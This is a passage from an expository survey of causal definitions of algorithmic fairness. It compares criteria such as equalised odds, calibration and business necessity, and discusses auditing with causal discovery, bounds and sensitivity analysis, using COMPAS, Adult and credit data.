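A counterfactually fair model usually looks less accurate on distorted data, because it ignores a link between group and outcome that helps to predict the distorted record. Anthis and Veitch's Theorem 1 concerns a population without the distortion. It states that the counterfactually fair model with the lowest loss on the distorted data also has the lowest loss of any model in the undistorted population, if the distortion is

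- selection on the features, or
- selection on the outcome that leaves the overall share of people with Y = 1 unchanged.

The bank example shows why selection on the features does no harm. Among the bank's customers, 80% of people with good records repay, as in the full population, so a model that learns from V learns the right probabilities. In the hospital example, the missing healthy people raise the share of ill people from 50% to 57%. A model trained on V would give people with V = 1 an 84% chance of illness, but the true figure is 80%. If the overall share had stayed at 50%, the estimate would have been correct. The theorem does not cover measurement error, because the training data never contain the true outcome.

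In the experiment, the benefit was largest under measurement error. The counterfactually fair model was less accurate than the ordinary model on the distorted data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the undistorted data (82.0% against 80.3%). A model trained on undistorted data reached 86.7%. Under selection on the outcome, the fair model was about one percentage point more accurate than the ordinary one, and under selection on the features there was no real difference.

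This is consistent with Nilforoshan and colleagues' finding that causal fairness criteria can lead to worse outcomes. In their college example, race affects graduation through educational opportunities, and better data collection would not remove that link.

### "Purely spurious" links

Theorem 1 and the experiment's method depend on an assumption that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, named "purely spurious":

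Y ⊥ X | V, A.

Given a person's group, the features X contain information about the outcome only in V, the part of X that the group does not affect. This assumption excludes any feature that the group affects and that is itself relevant to the outcome. For example, if race affects poverty and poverty affects crime, the link between race and crime is not purely spurious, however accurate the records are. Most disputes about lending, admissions and sentencing involve such features.

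Part of the correspondence holds without the assumption. Veitch and colleagues prove that when the features cause the outcome and nothing selects who enters the data, a counterfactually fair prediction satisfies demographic parity even if the group A affects relevant features. Under selection on the outcome, however, equalised odds fails if A affects a relevant feature M. The graph then contains the path V → Y ← M ← A, and holding the collider Y fixed opens that path.

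Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios both violate the assumption. In Scenario I (A → Y → X₂), the financial record X₂ predicts repayment within each group, and group affects the record through repayment. In Scenario II (A → X₃ → Y), wealth, X₃, predicts repayment within each group, and group affects wealth directly. Both scenarios also violate faithfulness, as explained earlier, but only once the designed scores are added. None of the scores is counterfactually fair in either scenario, since a change of group could change a person's record or wealth. The score R̃ nevertheless satisfies equalised odds, and the most accurate score, R\*, satisfies calibration. We therefore cannot use the correspondence to draw conclusions about the two lenders.

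Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, give a different correspondence that does cover both structures. They ask which criterion the most accurate model will satisfy:

| How the groups differ | Best model without the group | Best model with the group |
|---|---|---|
| In their features, but the same features imply the same chance of Y = 1 | calibration | calibration |
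| In how common Y = 1 is, but people with the same outcome have similar features | equalised odds | calibration |
| In other ways | neither, in general | calibration |

Scenario II belongs in the first row of the table, and Scenario I belongs in the second if the feature that reveals the group is left out. The criteria in the middle column match Hardt and colleagues' intuition that R\* is acceptable in Scenario II and R̃ is the fair score in Scenario I. But the table describes how accurate models behave, and an accurate model is not necessarily fair. Pfohl and colleagues conclude more modestly that unequal performance can be the expected result of accurate prediction for every group, so an auditor should state a causal graph before interpreting a difference in performance. They add that if the data omit people in ways that depend on the outcome and also on the features or the group, a model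 calibrated in the data may not be calibrated in the wider population.

### Why passing the test does not prove counterfactual fairness

Inferring a group criterion from counterfactual fairness requires only the graph, while the reverse inference requires faithfulness and is much weaker. Silva (2024), who helped introduce counterfactual fairness, gives a counterexample in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Suppose test scores are normally distributed in each group, and a school rates applicants by how many standard deviations they score above their own group's average. The ratings have the same distribution in both groups, so they satisfy demographic parity. Whether a given applicant would have had the same rating in the other group depends on the correlation between the score they got and the score they would have got. As with the pass-or-fail test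 described earlier, no experiment can measure that correlation.

Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independencies in the data limits how many people's predictions would change if their group did. For example, if exactly half of each group receives a positive prediction, changing people's group might alter nobody's prediction or everybody's. They also prove that when all variables are discrete and the attribute affects every feature, only constant predictions are counterfactually fair under almost every causal model.

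Faithfulness excludes such cases by assumption. This might be reasonable for a model that satisfies demographic parity without anyone having aimed for it. But Anthis and Veitch also suggest that developers enforce the matching criterion to achieve counterfactual fairness. A developer who trains a model under demographic parity is searching for combinations of features whose group differences cancel, which faithfulness rules out. Veitch and colleagues had already acknowledged that the matching independence is necessary but not sufficient, although enforcing it worked well in their experiments on text.

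With calibration, the reverse step can fail even without cancellation. Suppose the bank gives two points for a good financial record and one point for living in a district where most of group 1 lives. In both groups, 80% of customers with two or three points repay, and 20% of those with zero or one do. The score is calibrated because customers with the same score are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to, but some members of group 0 would have scored one point higher in group 1. The stricter version of calibration would rule this out, because two and three points would both become 0.8. In general, failing a test is evidence against counterfactual fairness if the graph is right, but passing one is weak evidence for it.

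### Equalised odds when the outcome comes last

Baer and colleagues use graphs to argue that equalised odds is usually the wrong criterion. Their lending example has three features, each with a different position in the graph:

hair colour ← race → credit rating → repayment ← interest rate.

Baer and colleagues ask which of three features a lender could use under each criterion: the interest rate, the credit rating or hair colour. Demographic parity allows the interest rate, which is independent of race. Calibration allows the credit rating, because race and repayment are independent once the rating is fixed. Equalised odds allows none of the three. It rules out the interest rate because repayment is a collider, as explained earlier, and it rules out the credit rating and hair colour because they remain related to race among people with the same repayment outcome. One would want a criterion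 to reject hair colour, but equalised odds does not distinguish it from features that affect repayment. Baer and colleagues therefore deny that the choice between equalised odds and calibration is just a matter of preference.

A small change to the graph can reverse the case for demographic parity too. To satisfy it, a lender could subtract each group's average credit rating and use only the remainder. In the graph above, this discards accurate information and favours the group with lower ratings. But suppose that the rating agency is biased and that repayment depends only on an applicant's reliability:

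race → credit rating ← reliability → repayment.

The subtraction now removes the bias and leaves reliability, so demographic parity does not reduce accuracy. Two lenders may disagree about this formula only because they have different beliefs about the rating agency.

The argument against equalised odds is strong for forecasts, where the outcome comes last, but much weaker for diagnosis. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, consider a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. The disease is already present and affects the image, and so does the patient's sex:

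pneumonia → image ← sex.

Sex and pneumonia may be correlated in a hospital's records, but neither causes the other. In this case, Makar and D'Amour prove that a model satisfying equalised odds has the same expected loss no matter how that correlation changes, as long as the overall rate of pneumonia stays the same.

Suppose a model misses 10% of pneumonia cases in women and 30% in men. It misses 14% of cases at a hospital where women are 80% of pneumonia patients, but 26% at one where they are 20%. A model that misses 20% in each sex misses 20% at both hospitals. Equalised odds is therefore useful here even to someone who cares only about accuracy. Makar and D'Amour also prove that the best model with this stability satisfies equalised odds. Their result requires that the signs of disease in the image can be separated from the effects of sex. They warn that this requirement fails for electrocardiograms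 and age, since the same heart condition looks very different in a child and an adult.

### Separation by signal

For forecasts, Baer and colleagues would replace the outcome with its predictable part, the signal described earlier. In their graph, the features and the group determine the signal θ, and independent noise ε accounts for the rest of the outcome:

features and group → θ → Y ← ε.

A prediction R satisfies separation by signal if R ⊥ A | θ, where A is the group. For a yes-or-no outcome Y, θ is the true probability that Y = 1. An accurate prediction is a function of θ, so holding θ fixed blocks the paths from the group to the prediction. Those paths stay open when only Y is held fixed, because Y contains noise as well as the signal.

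This criterion can detect some discrimination that calibration misses. The bank described earlier scores applicants only by postcode, and its scores can be calibrated by race. But they fail separation by signal. Among applicants who each have a 95% chance of repaying, black applicants would have lower scores on average because more of them live in postcodes with low repayment rates.

In practice, an analyst has to replace θ with another prediction S that seems more accurate than R. Baer and colleagues interpret a test for bias in police searches this way. The test estimates each person's probability of carrying contraband and checks whether officers search people of different races at different thresholds of that probability. An analyst can also compare a model that ignores race with one whose coefficients vary by race. But if S relies on distorted arrest records, R can pass by reproducing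 the distortion.

Separation by signal is also an observational criterion, because the joint distribution of the recorded variables determines θ. In both of Hardt and colleagues' scenarios, R\* satisfies the criterion because θ is a function of R\*, while R̃ fails it. R\* passes even in Scenario I, where the lender adds a bonus for group membership, so the criterion does not support the objection that profiling is wrong even when it is accurate.

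### Business necessity

Some causal graphs support none of the three main criteria. Baer and colleagues imagine a college that predicts which applicants would drop out. Race affects both admission test scores and socioeconomic status, and both affect dropping out. If the college accepts the influence of race through test scores but not through socioeconomic status, the appropriate criterion is that predictions be independent of race among applicants with the same test score.

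Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, turn this kind of choice into a general method. They name it after business necessity, the defence in disparate-impact cases described earlier. For each causal path from the attribute to the prediction, the analyst decides whether business necessity covers it:

- if it does not, the attribute must have no effect on the prediction along that path;
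- if it does, the effect on the prediction must equal the effect on the outcome along the same path.

The condition for accepted paths limits how much influence they can carry, whereas labelling a variable as resolving lets any amount through. Under this condition, a lender that accepts income as relevant may reflect the effect of income on repayment but not exaggerate it.

Suppose membership of group 1 lowers average earnings by $6,000, $4,000 of it through schooling and $2,000 directly. If business necessity covers neither path, the two groups' average predictions must be equal, as demographic parity requires. If it covers only schooling, they must differ by $4,000. If it covers both, they must differ by $6,000, as an accurate model's predictions would.

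Plečko and Bareinboim connect this last case to calibration by splitting the calibration gap into two terms. One is the effect of the attribute on the outcome among people with a given prediction. The other comes from other differences between members of the two groups who have the same prediction. The terms cancel when the prediction carries the full effect of the attribute. In the example, someone in group 1 with predicted earnings of $50,000 must have other advantages worth $6,000, which offset the effect of the group.

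Matching the effects does not guarantee calibration, which also requires that the model use its information well. Suppose that the only path is a direct one, and that 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 repay. A lender that approves a random 60% of group 0 and a random 40% of group 1 reproduces the gap in repayment rates exactly, but 60% of its approved applicants in group 0 repay, compared with 40% in group 1.

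### Business necessity in the COMPAS data

In Plečko and Bareinboim's graph for COMPAS, age and sex are related to race but not caused by it, while juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge may be effects of race. They imagine a court that allows differences due to age and sex and forbids all others. The table gives each part's contribution, in percentage points, to the gap between non-white and white defendants.

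| Part of the gap | Recorded reoffending | COMPAS predictions | Adjusted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 | 6.00 | −0.72 |
| Indirect, through offences and charge | 5.06 | 7.73 | 0.25 |
| Spurious, through age and sex | 3.17 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| Total | 8.15 | 17.48 | 2.28 |

COMPAS fails this court's test on the direct and indirect parts. It passes on the spurious part, because that part does not differ significantly from the spurious part of the gap in reoffending. Plečko and Bareinboim's adjusted predictions pass on all three parts.

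The direct part is the easiest to misread because it includes every influence of race that does not run through the recorded variables. Outsiders do not know exactly which features COMPAS uses, and a question about the defendant's neighbourhood would count as direct, so the six points do not prove that the program takes race as an input. The estimates also assume that the graph omits no common causes. Under that assumption, the data determine all three parts, unlike the parts of an error-rate gap, because the calculation does not condition on the outcome.

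Plečko and Bareinboim repeated the adjustment for four possible rulings on which paths business necessity covers. When it covered no path, the predictions came closest to demographic parity and were the worst calibrated. When it covered both the indirect and spurious paths, they were the best calibrated and the furthest from demographic parity. The two criteria therefore still conflict, but the method replaces the choice between them with a choice about which paths business necessity covers. A court or regulator can debate that choice in terms of schooling or prior convictions.

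*Mind the Gap* (2024) further divides business necessity into weak and strong forms, which differ in whether they allow a threshold to turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in decisions. If everyone in group 0 has a 52% chance of repaying and everyone in group 1 a 48% chance, a cutoff of 50% approves all of group 0 and nobody in group 1. Weak business necessity would allow the four-point difference in scores but not the extra 96 points that the cutoff creates, while strong business necessity would allow both. A court must also decide when to accept a path at all, and *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) reports that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a large enough loss of accuracy as a justification.

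### Where the accounts disagree

In all three accounts, no single criterion suits every case, and the analyst must commit to a graph. The accounts differ most over features that are relevant to the outcome and affected by group membership, such as wealth in Scenario II. Anthis and Veitch's correspondence excludes such features. A score based on wealth satisfies Baer and colleagues' criterion, because it tracks each applicant's real chance of repaying. For Plečko and Bareinboim, the score is acceptable only if business necessity covers the path through wealth.

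They also give equalised odds very different roles. Anthis and Veitch consider it the right criterion under selection on the outcome, while Baer and colleagues would reserve it for the rare features that are effects of the outcome. It has no natural place in Plečko and Bareinboim's scheme. In Scenario II, for example, R̃ makes the gap in approvals smaller than the gap in repayment but does not eliminate it. The only path in that scenario runs through wealth, so R̃ fails whether or not business necessity covers that path.

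The choice between the accounts depends partly on facts, such as whether the police record the same conduct equally often in each group, which can change which criterion is appropriate. It also depends on moral judgments, such as whether a lender may rely on wealth that past discrimination has shaped. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, explains that causal methods can separate a biased test question from a real difference in ability only if the graph is accurate and someone has justified the paths it treats as permissible.

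## What can be concluded when the causal graph is unknown

Causal definitions of fairness need a graph, and an auditor seldom has one that everyone accepts. There are four ways to proceed without one:

| Method | What the auditor supplies | What the auditor gets | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal discovery | data, plus assumptions such as faithfulness | one graph, often with some directions left open | small samples, hidden common causes, effects that cancel |
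| Testing many graphs | data, plus facts such as the order of events | a result for every graph that fits | the true graph may not be on the list |
| Bounds | a graph that allows for hidden causes | the range of effects that fit the data | the range may be too wide to be useful |
| Sensitivity analysis | a limit on the size of some bias | the range of results at that limit | nobody knows how large the bias really is |

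### Learning the graph from data

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, too many to compare by hand. Causal discovery algorithms narrow them down in different ways.

PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, tests which variables are independent. Suppose the true graph is

race → credit rating → repayment ← interest rate.

PC starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes the line between any two that are independent, either overall or when other variables are held fixed. Here it removes the lines from the interest rate to race and to the credit rating. It also removes the line between race and repayment, because they become independent once the credit rating is fixed. Three lines remain:

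race — credit rating — repayment — interest rate.

PC next searches for colliders. The credit rating and the interest rate are independent when repayment is not held fixed, so repayment is a collider, and PC turns the lines from both variables into arrows pointing to repayment. Race and repayment are independent only when the credit rating is held fixed, so the credit rating is not a collider. The line between race and the credit rating stays undirected because either direction fits the data. An auditor who knows that race comes first can draw the arrow from race to the credit rating.

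PC assumes that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. FCI (Fast Causal Inference) uses similar tests without this assumption, and its conclusions are more cautious. In the example, it would rule out repayment as a cause of the credit rating but leave open whether the rating causes repayment or a hidden variable affects both. If the auditor added that race comes first, FCI could infer that the rating affects repayment, but a hidden variable might still connect race and the rating.

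GES (Greedy Equivalence Search) scores each graph higher if it fits the data well and lower if it needs many parameters. The algorithm starts with a graph that has no arrows and repeatedly adds the arrow that improves the score most. When no addition helps, it removes arrows as long as that improves the score.

With unlimited data, PC and GES reach the same set of equivalent graphs if faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes. In finite samples, PC can carry an early error into later steps, and the penalty in GES can make it drop a weak but real link. All three algorithms rely on faithfulness, so an auditor should not run them on designed scores like those in Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios.

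In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran the three algorithms on the Adult census data, with a salary above $50,000 as the outcome. PC found a direct path from sex to salary and several indirect ones, through variables such as marital status and weekly working hours. GES found a direct path from sex to salary but no directed path from race. FCI left race, sex and age unresolved. Of the attributes under study, it found a fully directed path to salary only from marital status.

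The results of PC and FCI conflict less than they seem to, since FCI assumes less and so leaves more causal relationships undetermined. But auditors who each ran only one algorithm could reach very different conclusions depending on which they chose. Zanna and colleagues do not say which graph is closest to the truth. The data also omit possible causes of unequal pay, such as inherited wealth and unequal access to education.

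*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compares learned graphs with one drawn up with a medical expert. The data covered 299 patients with heart failure, and the expert graph connected 27 pairs of variables. The fourth algorithm in the table, ICA-LiNGAM, assumes linear effects and noise that is not normally distributed.

| Algorithm | Expert's connections found | Other connections added |
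|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 of 27 | 4 |
| FCI | 7 of 27 | 4 |
| GES | 6 of 27 | 1 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 10 of 27 | 3 |

The estimated direct effect of gender on the risk of death was −6.88% under the expert graph and +3.17% under the FCI graph. The estimated indirect effect also changed sign, from −4.48% to +5.03%.

The change of sign in the direct effect is weak evidence, because neither estimate differs significantly from zero. Under the expert graph, the standard deviations of the direct and indirect effects exceeded 39%. That graph also relies on a single expert and contains loops, which these algorithms do not allow. The clearer finding is that the choice of graph changed what the audit measured. Ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, was a mediator in both graphs, but every other variable changed from a mediator under the expert graph to a source of spurious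 effects under the FCI graph.

### Testing a result against many graphs

If the data fit several graphs, an auditor can check whether all of them lead to the same conclusion. A natural set to check is a Markov equivalence class, which contains all the graphs that imply the same independencies. If the assumptions of the algorithm that inferred the class hold, the auditor can rely on the arrows that have the same direction in every graph in the class, but not on those whose direction varies.

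Suppose that group membership, district of residence and income are all correlated, and that each pair stays correlated when the third variable is held fixed. The variables then have six possible causal orders. Since group membership comes first, only two are left, one in which district affects income and one in which income affects district.

Suppose also that the equations are linear and that there are no hidden common causes. On average, members of group 1 earn $5,000 less than members of group 0, and $1,500 less than group 0 members in the same district. Group membership lowers income by $5,000 under both graphs. But if district affects income, $3,500 of this effect runs through district, and if income determines where people can afford to live, none of it does. The data therefore show the total effect, but not whether housing segregation causes most of it.

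A developer can sometimes build a counterfactually fair model without knowing the direction of every arrow in the causal graph. Zuo and colleagues proved in 2022 that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the protected attribute does not affect in any of the candidate graphs. This restriction may leave few useful features.

An auditor of an existing model can instead measure how much the answer varies. The method in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) has four steps:

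1. Draw many random samples from the data and run a discovery algorithm on each, ruling out arrows known to be impossible.
2. List every graph in each resulting equivalence class.
3. Fit equations to each graph and calculate what each person's features would have been in the other group.
4. Run the model on those features and count how many predictions change.

Valério and colleagues applied this to three models they had trained on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending without using race. They assumed that race, age and sex come before criminal records and do not affect one another. The procedure produced 352 graphs, and the table gives the average results across them.

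| Model | White defendants whose prediction would change from "will not reoffend" to "will reoffend" if they were black | Black defendants whose prediction would change from "will reoffend" to "will not reoffend" if they were white |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% | 37.2% |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% | 28.2% |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 39.1% |

Each percentage is a share of the defendants in that group who originally received the first prediction. The 95% ranges across graphs were less than five percentage points wide, so the finding that the models are counterfactually unfair does not depend on choosing one of these graphs. The finding still assumes linear equations and no hidden common causes.

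Specifying the time order of the variables can change an audit's conclusion. When Valério and colleagues tested income models on the Adult data without specifying an order, the audit suggested no discrimination against women, but with great uncertainty. When they specified that sex comes before education, marital status and occupation, the audit showed with high confidence that the models were unfair to women. The models did not use sex as an input, so they pass automatically in any graph where no arrow leaves sex, because changing sex then changes none of their inputs. The time order rules out graphs in which, for example, marital status causes a person's sex.

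Incorrect restrictions could be just as influential. In a simulation, Valério and colleagues first required only that the protected attribute come before the two features. With logistic regression, changing the group turned 58% of negative predictions positive (range 50% to 67%). When they replaced that requirement with a ban on a direct arrow from the attribute to one feature, the share fell to 0.4% (range 0% to 7%). The ranges do not overlap, although both come from the same data. Each range reflects uncertainty only about the graphs the analyst allowed.

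Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, uses a set of graphs to train a fairer model. The goal is interventional fairness, which requires that

Pr(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(E = e)) = Pr(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(E = e))

for every prediction y, every pair of groups a and a′, and every value e of the features E that the analyst accepts as legitimate. For example, a physical test score might be legitimate in hiring for heavy manual work. This is weaker than counterfactual fairness because it compares whole populations, in which opposite effects on different people can cancel out.

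To calculate these probabilities, the developer must adjust for common causes of the protected attribute and other variables, and different graphs require different adjustments. Chikahara's method lists the possible adjustments, calculates the unfairness under each, and penalises the largest value during training. If the largest value is zero and one of the adjustments is correct, the true unfairness is zero. The method also groups related variables into clusters and learns a graph of the clusters, which takes far fewer independence tests than learning a graph of individual variables.

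The next table gives the average results on three data sets. Accuracy is the area under the ROC curve. Unfairness is a distance between distributions of predictions, and is zero when they are identical.

| Data | | No constraint | Protected attributes removed | Worst-case penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Accuracy | 0.874 | 0.805 | 0.829 |
| | Unfairness | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| German credit | Accuracy | 0.762 | 0.695 | 0.760 |
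| | Unfairness | 0.173 | 0.101 | 0.065 |
| Online students | Accuracy | 0.697 | 0.654 | 0.660 |
| | Unfairness | 0.061 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The worst-case penalty gave better averages than removing the protected attributes on all three data sets. The improvement is clearest for German credit. On the Adult data, unfairness varied so much between runs that the small differences are less convincing. The true graphs are unknown, so Chikahara measured unfairness with graphs from earlier research. The results would change if those graphs were wrong. The method also assumes no hidden common causes.

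### Bounding an effect

Partial identification can account for hidden causes. The analyst considers every causal model that fits both the data and a given graph, calculates the effect of interest in each, and reports the lowest and highest values.

In the pass-or-fail test described earlier, which 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 pass, the share of people whose result would change with their group is between 20% and 100%. The lower limit is above zero, so group membership must affect some people's results, whatever the equations. Further assumptions can narrow the range. For example, if belonging to group 1 never helps anyone pass, the share is exactly 20%.

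Rho and colleagues applied this approach to COMPAS scores above 5. They used FCI and the order of events to choose one graph for each protected attribute, allowing for hidden common causes. Their algorithm then sampled models that fit the data and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Some models that fit the data gave results outside that range, so its endpoints are not absolute limits.

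The age analysis compared defendants over 30 with younger ones. The spurious part of the difference in high scores was between −26.1 and 31.6 percentage points. Some models that fit the data have a large positive value and others a large negative one, so the analysis does not determine the sign of the spurious part or show that it is close to zero. More records would reduce the sampling error, but not the uncertainty from hidden causes.

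The estimate of the direct effect of age was more informative. If COMPAS had treated defendants over 30 as younger but left their criminal records unchanged, their chance of a high score would have risen by between 3.3 and 45.1 percentage points. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but the whole range is above zero.

For race, the spurious part was between 23.5 and 27.7 points, which seems much more precise. But the graph contained no directed path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects were zero by assumption. The entire observed gap of 25.4 points between black defendants and everyone else therefore had to be spurious. Plečko and Bareinboim's graph, described earlier, contains such paths, and they attributed most of the gap between non-white and white defendants to direct and indirect effects. The two analyses group defendants differently, but they disagree mainly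 because they assume different graphs, and the narrow range does not account for the possibility that the graph is wrong.

### How strong would a hidden bias have to be?

An auditor can also use sensitivity analysis to find how large a bias would overturn a conclusion. The auditor calculates bounds for a small bias, then repeats the calculation for larger ones until the bounds allow a different conclusion.

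Suppose an employer's model screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In each group, 100 applicants are recorded as good workers, and the model selects 80 of them. The true positive rate is 80% in both groups, so the model satisfies equal opportunity. But some of the records may be wrong, and the auditor does not know which.

| Wrong records in each group | Lowest possible true positive rate | Highest possible true positive rate | Largest possible gap |
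|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Up to 1% | 73% | 89% | 16 points |
| Up to 2% | 67% | 100% | 33 points |
| Up to 5% | 53% | 100% | 47 points |

With 50 wrong records, for example, the model might have rejected 50 good workers who were recorded as bad. The true positive rate would then be 80/150, or 53%. In the other group, the 20 rejected workers recorded as good might actually be bad, which would make the rate 100%. A few errors change the rate this much because only a tenth of the applicants are good workers. The selection rates stay the same because they do not depend on who is a good worker.

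Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, applied this kind of analysis to 14 data sets. They trained three types of classifier (logistic regression, naive Bayes and decision trees) to satisfy various fairness criteria. They calculated how large the true violations could be if the outcomes were wrong, if the data left people out, or if another of the organisation's policies, such as the interest rate a bank charges, had affected the outcome. The calculations use only the protected attribute, the outcome and the prediction, so an outside auditor could repeat them.

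One audit used the Adult data to test a model trained to satisfy equalised odds. It allowed for up to 5% of outcomes being wrong and up to 5% of the population missing from the data. Under these limits, the largest possible violation of equalised odds reached the measure's maximum, so the audit could not rule out even the most extreme violation.

Across the data sets, demographic parity was the most robust criterion. Equalised odds was less robust than equality of either error rate alone, because Fawkes and colleagues measure it by whichever gap is larger. Equal precision was generally even less robust. Demographic parity ignores outcomes, so errors in the outcomes cannot affect it. But it also cannot show whether the model rejects more good workers in one group, so its robustness is not a moral argument for using it.

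These worst-case results assume that the errors fall wherever they do the most damage. They show that an audit may fail to establish fairness, not that the model is likely to be unfair. But Fawkes and colleagues found at least one of the three problems in every benchmark data set tied to a real decision, and all three in about 60% of those data sets.

Extra assumptions can make a result look more secure. Fawkes and colleagues consider records of reoffending in which the only errors are undetected offences. If, within each group, detection does not depend on a defendant's features, the measured false negative rate is correct however many offences the police miss. If detection does depend on features such as neighbourhood, the true rate may be much higher or lower. Fawkes and colleagues advise auditors to start with few assumptions and add others one at a time to see which ones determine the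 result.

The same reasoning applies to hidden common causes. Suppose that within each group, having a particular type of name has a correlation of −0.20 with managers' ratings. An auditor suspects that managers penalise the name, but family wealth might affect both the name and the rating. If all the variables have a standard deviation of 1 and the effects are linear, wealth contributes the product of its two effects to the correlation. It could explain the whole correlation if, for example, its effects were −0.45 on the name and 0.45 on the rating. Both are more than twice as large as the effects of the strongest recorded family characteristic if those are −0.2 and 0.2, which would explain only −0.04. This comparison does not prove that managers penalise the name, but a critic who attributes the whole correlation to wealth would have to argue that wealth has such large effects.

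Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to counterfactual fairness in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. As Valério and colleagues explain, the method keeps the graph fixed and varies how strongly the hidden influences on different variables are correlated. The analyst can then bound how unfair a model might be if background factors are not independent, contrary to the usual assumption. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, derive bounds on causal measures of fairness for several kinds of hidden confounding and train models to limit the worst violation within those bounds. Both methods require a judgement about how much hidden confounding is plausible, which the data alone cannot establish.

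### "No path was found" and "no path exists"

An audit may fail to find a causal path because there is none, because the sample is too small, because effects cancel out, or because the data omit a variable on the path. Zanna and colleagues warn that people can easily overlook these possibilities when they turn a technical result into an official conclusion. For example, "the algorithm found no path from race to salary in these data" can become "race does not affect salary".

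*Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this mistake can happen, using 100 simulated records from a known graph of Alzheimer's disease. In that graph, sex affects brain volume, which affects a cognitive test score. PC and two other algorithms found no path from sex to the score, so the estimated effect was zero. GES found nine paths, including the correct one, and its estimate of the total effect had the correct sign. This was partly luck, because the effects along the nine paths largely cancelled and the effect along the correct path had the wrong sign.

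A language model, GPT-4o mini from July 2024, also generated 15 graphs from descriptions of the variables, and 12 of them led to the wrong conclusion about the effect of sex. This is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a mostly accurate graph can still be useless for an audit. One prompting method produced the most accurate graphs on average, but all five of its graphs missed the path from sex to the test score. Omitting one of the graph's 19 arrows, the one from sex to brain volume, is enough to remove the effect entirely.

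Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors attach a "Causal Card" to each causal claim about fairness. The card has six parts, shown here with shortened entries from their Adult data example.

| Part of the card | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and claim | whether race, sex, age or marital status has a causal path to a salary above $50,000 |
| Graphs considered | the results of PC, GES and FCI |
| Assumptions and omissions | no direct data on discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education |
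| Stability | the paths from race and sex depend on the algorithm |
| Status of the claim | sensitive to assumptions, or unresolved |
| Response | draw no firm conclusion from any single graph without further evidence |

Evidence may be good for one path in a causal graph and poor for another, so each causal claim has to be judged resolved or unresolved separately. If the possible harm is serious, an institution might be justified in restricting a system or monitoring it more closely before anyone has established the cause of a disparity.

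Zanna and colleagues have not tested the cards with auditors or decision makers. They acknowledge that an institution might play down uncertainty to get a system approved, or emphasise it to avoid fixing one. A card can make this easier to notice, but it gives no way to decide which alternative graphs are plausible enough to include.

People may also still disagree after seeing the same evidence. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) simulates two loan officers who use the same German credit data but disagree about one arrow in the causal graph. One believes gender directly affects credit risk, and the other believes it does so only through variables such as savings and loan size. Each officer's graph leads to a different model, and both models approve applicants with at least a 70% predicted chance of being a good risk.

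| | Officer with the direct arrow | Officer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24.0% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The officers make different decisions about 65 of the 300 test applicants, or 21.7%. Accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either model, and both are only slightly better than guessing. More accurate models might differ on fewer applicants, so this percentage may not apply to real lenders.

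Álvarez treats the graphs as competing views of the world and does not try to merge them. This makes the disagreement visible, but some of it concerns facts that further evidence could settle. For example, the officers could collect better data on income and employment and check whether gender still helps to predict repayment.
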